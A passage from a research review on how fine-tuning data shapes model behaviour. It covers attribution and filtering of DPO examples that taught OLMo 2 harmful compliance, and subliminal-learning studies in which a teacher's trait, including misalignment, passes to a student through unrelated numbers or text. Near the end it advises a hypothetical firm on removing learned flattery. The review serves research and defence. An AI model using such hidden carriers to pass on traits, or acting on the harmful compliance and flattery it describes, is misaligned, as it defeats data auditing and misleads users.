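*Response Tuning* (2024) is an earlier example of the second explanation. Instruction tuning normally uses pairs of instructions and responses. The researchers trained models only on the responses, and these models could still follow a wide range of instructions, nearly as helpfully as models trained on the pairs. The training data no longer showed how a response depends on a request, so the models had almost certainly learned that during pretraining. They could still have learned the style and format of a good answer from the responses.

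Refusal behaved differently in every test. Removing the top-scored examples reduced it, and training on code didn't produce it, but it reappeared when Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data. Adding those examples was therefore enough to teach refusal, which is much stronger evidence of their effect than the removal result alone.

Validating feelings is harder to explain. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off answers from the officially fine-tuned model just before the behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the untuned one continue them. The results suggested that fine-tuning taught refusal and the validation of feelings, whereas most of the other behaviours were already there. If so, the second explanation doesn't account for validating feelings, and either the scoring missed the responsible examples or many other examples each contribute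 a little.

### What the commenters disputed

One commenter called the post's title misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. Another commenter pointed out that OLMo 3's midtraining data resembles its fine-tuning data. The team replied that it had repeated key experiments without midtraining for this reason.

The most specific challenge concerns Rosser and Lee's result on bold text. They removed the asterisks that produce bold type from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right data did reduce bold text in the answers. The commenter thought the original edit had covered only the coding examples, although the post describes removing every pair of asterisks. The commenter also found bold text in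 69% of the starting model's answers when using a chat template, compared with 29% in the original study. If 69% is closer to the truth, fine-tuning had less effect on bold text, which left less for the edit to remove. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, so the correct figure is still uncertain.

In a third exchange, a researcher who had worked on a similar effect, called phantom transfer, wrote that a trait had persisted after his team removed every example that seemed likely to induce it. He suspected that features scattered through the text make the model adopt a persona, and that the trait comes with it. The person who replied favoured a simpler view. In one of these datasets the trait was a fondness for Catholicism, and a real expert on Catholicism might notice that every document leans slightly towards it. If so, a good enough reader can see what carries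 the trait, and the first explanation is correct. A fair test would be to have experts sort the documents without knowing which ones came from the biased source.

### Why filtering worked on OLMo 2

Goodfire obtained a much better result with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of OLMo 2 7B's training. Each DPO example contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests, with or without a harmless formatting instruction such as a limit of 50 words. After DPO, it sometimes complied if the user added such an instruction.

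To find the responsible examples, the researchers took 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each, they subtracted the model's average activations on a refusal from those on a harmful answer, then averaged the 150 differences into a single vector, b. They gave each training example a vector d in the same way, subtracting the activations on its rejected response from those on its accepted one. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

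score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

A score near 1 means the example pushes the model towards the harmful behaviour, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it. Many of the highest-scoring examples were mislabelled, with a harmful answer accepted and a refusal rejected.

The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-scoring examples, about 8% of the 378,341, and repeated the DPO run. In another run, they kept those examples but swapped the accepted and rejected responses. The table shows the rate of harmful answers to 120 test prompts, each answered 100 times.

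| Edit to 30,000 examples | Chosen by the probe | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Responses swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

The rate of harmful answers was 7.63% with the full data. Removing the examples cut that rate by 63%, or by 57% compared with removing random examples. Swapping them cut it by 78%, but swapping trains the model to refuse where it had been trained to comply, so this reduction doesn't measure how much the original examples had taught it. Swapping random examples also reduced harmful answers by about a third.

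Random removal also shows roughly how much the results vary. The harmful rate was 6.78% after removing 3,000 random examples, 8.18% after 12,000 and 6.67% after 30,000. The reported error margins of around half a percentage point cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The probe's advantage at 30,000 is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but smaller differences between scoring methods could be chance.

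| | Rosser and Lee | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | OLMo 3 7B after midtraining | OLMo 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning |
| Training | Supervised, with a rank-64 adapter | DPO |
| Examples | About 25,000 | 378,341 |
| Share removed | 10% or 25% | Up to 8% |
| Behaviours | Seven, mostly broad habits | One, with a specific trigger |
| Better than random removal? | Generally only for refusal | Yes |

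The share of data removed can't explain the difference, since Goodfire removed the smaller share. The state of the starting model probably explains part of it. OLMo 2 rarely showed the harmful behaviour before DPO, and OLMo 3 refused so little before fine-tuning that a change of role alone can't account for the increase in refusals. In both cases, the model then learned something new from a recognisable group of examples.

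The form of the data may also help. Both responses in a DPO example answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves whatever the training rewards. From an ordinary fine-tuning response, a model learns topic, tone, format and length all at once. Goodfire studied one family of models and one harmful behaviour, and lists supervised fine-tuning as untested. The comparison therefore can't show which difference matters most.

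### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning show that the third explanation, a hidden carrier, is possible. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's output, even when that output has nothing to do with the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original procedure closely:

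- A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, for example.
- The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
- A filter discards any continuation that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
- A fresh copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the system prompt.
- The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal.

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original filter discarded 23% to 38% of the number data. The student still picked up the preference. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and reasoning traces in place of numbers.

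The essential control is a student trained on numbers that the same model wrote under a neutral prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used this control to study what the student learns in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing the shift along this direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. The control student's shift had a similarity of only about 0.1 to that direction.

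The effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues used a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter, but only to 10.3% with rank 512. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. With the rank-32 adapter, the share was only 12.9% when the test omitted the system prompt that had accompanied the training data. A researcher who tests under the wrong prompt could therefore miss a hidden carrier. The firm's rank-64 adapter is in the range where Nief and colleagues found strong effects.

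A preference score may also overstate what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that teachers in these experiments usually like the target animal. A student that names owls may have learned to like them, or only to mention them.

### Do the two models have to match?

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as almost a random network when it writes numbers. On this account, a preference for owls changes the numbers in an arbitrary way that depends on the teacher's weights, so only a student with nearly the same weights can learn the preference from those numbers.

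Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a match between teacher and student helps greatly but isn't necessary. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training, that differ in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

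| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, which contradicts the claim that low-rank adapters cause it. The findings may disagree because the models differed, since Nief and colleagues worked mainly with chat models of 4 and 7 billion parameters.

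Preferences can pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Training a different base model on the firm's edited dialogues would therefore be an unreliable test for a hidden signal in them. If flattery persisted in the second model, the cause could still be something in the text that no reader would notice.

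### Separating the teacher from the data

In ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text, the teacher both writes the text and supplies the trait. Askin and colleagues separated these roles with distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so the text can come from any source. The teachers were copies of the student they had made misaligned by training them on one kind of harmful answer.

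The first Llama-3.1-8B students were trained in the ordinary way on the teachers' answers to varied, harmless prompts, after misaligned answers had been filtered out. On average, 57.6% of their test answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the teachers wrote solutions to maths problems instead, the rate was 25.6%, even though each epoch contained more than six times as many examples. Switching to maths therefore blocked much of the transfer but not all of it.

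In distillation, the teacher mattered more than the training text. Students of a Qwen3-14B teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on the teacher's own responses, and 51.7% when trained on responses from a model misaligned on summarising sports texts. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model supplied the responses, the rate was only 12.8%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment spreads, while the data controls how much of it the student picks up.

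Distillation on reference solutions to the maths problems, which the teachers had not written, still led to 21.8% misaligned answers, compared with 28.0% for the teachers' own solutions. But the teachers supplied a probability for every token of the reference solutions, and those probabilities could have passed on the trait. The experiment therefore doesn't show that text a teacher didn't write can carry its trait in ordinary fine-tuning.

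### Which filler would break a hidden carrier?

Random padding from an independent source should break this kind of carrier at the positions it fills. Filler written by the same teacher might not. Both statements are inferences, since none of these studies padded part of a response, but they follow from the gradient worked out earlier. If a source writes token v with probability q(v) and the student predicts it with probability p(v), the average gradient for that token's score is:

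average gradient for v = p(v) − q(v)

Suppose a neutral model writes the digit 7 10% of the time, and a teacher, a copy trained to prefer owls, writes it 12% of the time. The student starts as a copy of the neutral model, so on the teacher's numbers the average gradient of its loss with respect to the score of 7 is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Training therefore raises that score, and because the same parameters also affect animal names, the student's preference for owls may rise too. If the digits come from a random number generator instead, 7 appears 10% of the time regardless of the teacher's preference. This random filler can still change the student, but not in a direction that depends on the teacher's trait.

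The neutral-number controls support the first half of this inference, because students trained entirely on such numbers don't acquire the trait. The nearest test of the second half is another experiment by Tang and colleagues. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw at those frequencies. The draws did not depend on the prompt or earlier numbers, so only the frequencies came from the teacher. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

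Random filler is therefore independent of the text it replaces only if its word frequencies are too. Shuffling the words of a compliment, or drawing filler words from the firm's own dialogues, could preserve part of a pattern that carries the behaviour, whereas uniformly random tokens would break it. How much is preserved seems to depend on the model. In the original experiments, shuffling the numbers within each response largely eliminated the transfer.

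The same caution applies to text swapped in as filler. Suppose a copy of the firm's model, prompted to be charming, wrote all 1,000 dialogues. A sentence about opening hours from one of them contains no flattery, but it might still teach flattery because the same model wrote it. The firm should take its filler from people or an unrelated model.

Even perfect filler would replace only the compliments, and the charming model would still have written everything else, so flattery could persist under both removal and random padding. To test whether the remaining text carries the flattery, the firm would have to replace all the responses, for example by having a copy without the charming prompt answer the same customers. That would also change the visible tone, so the firm also needs the arm in which people rewrite the responses in the same tone.
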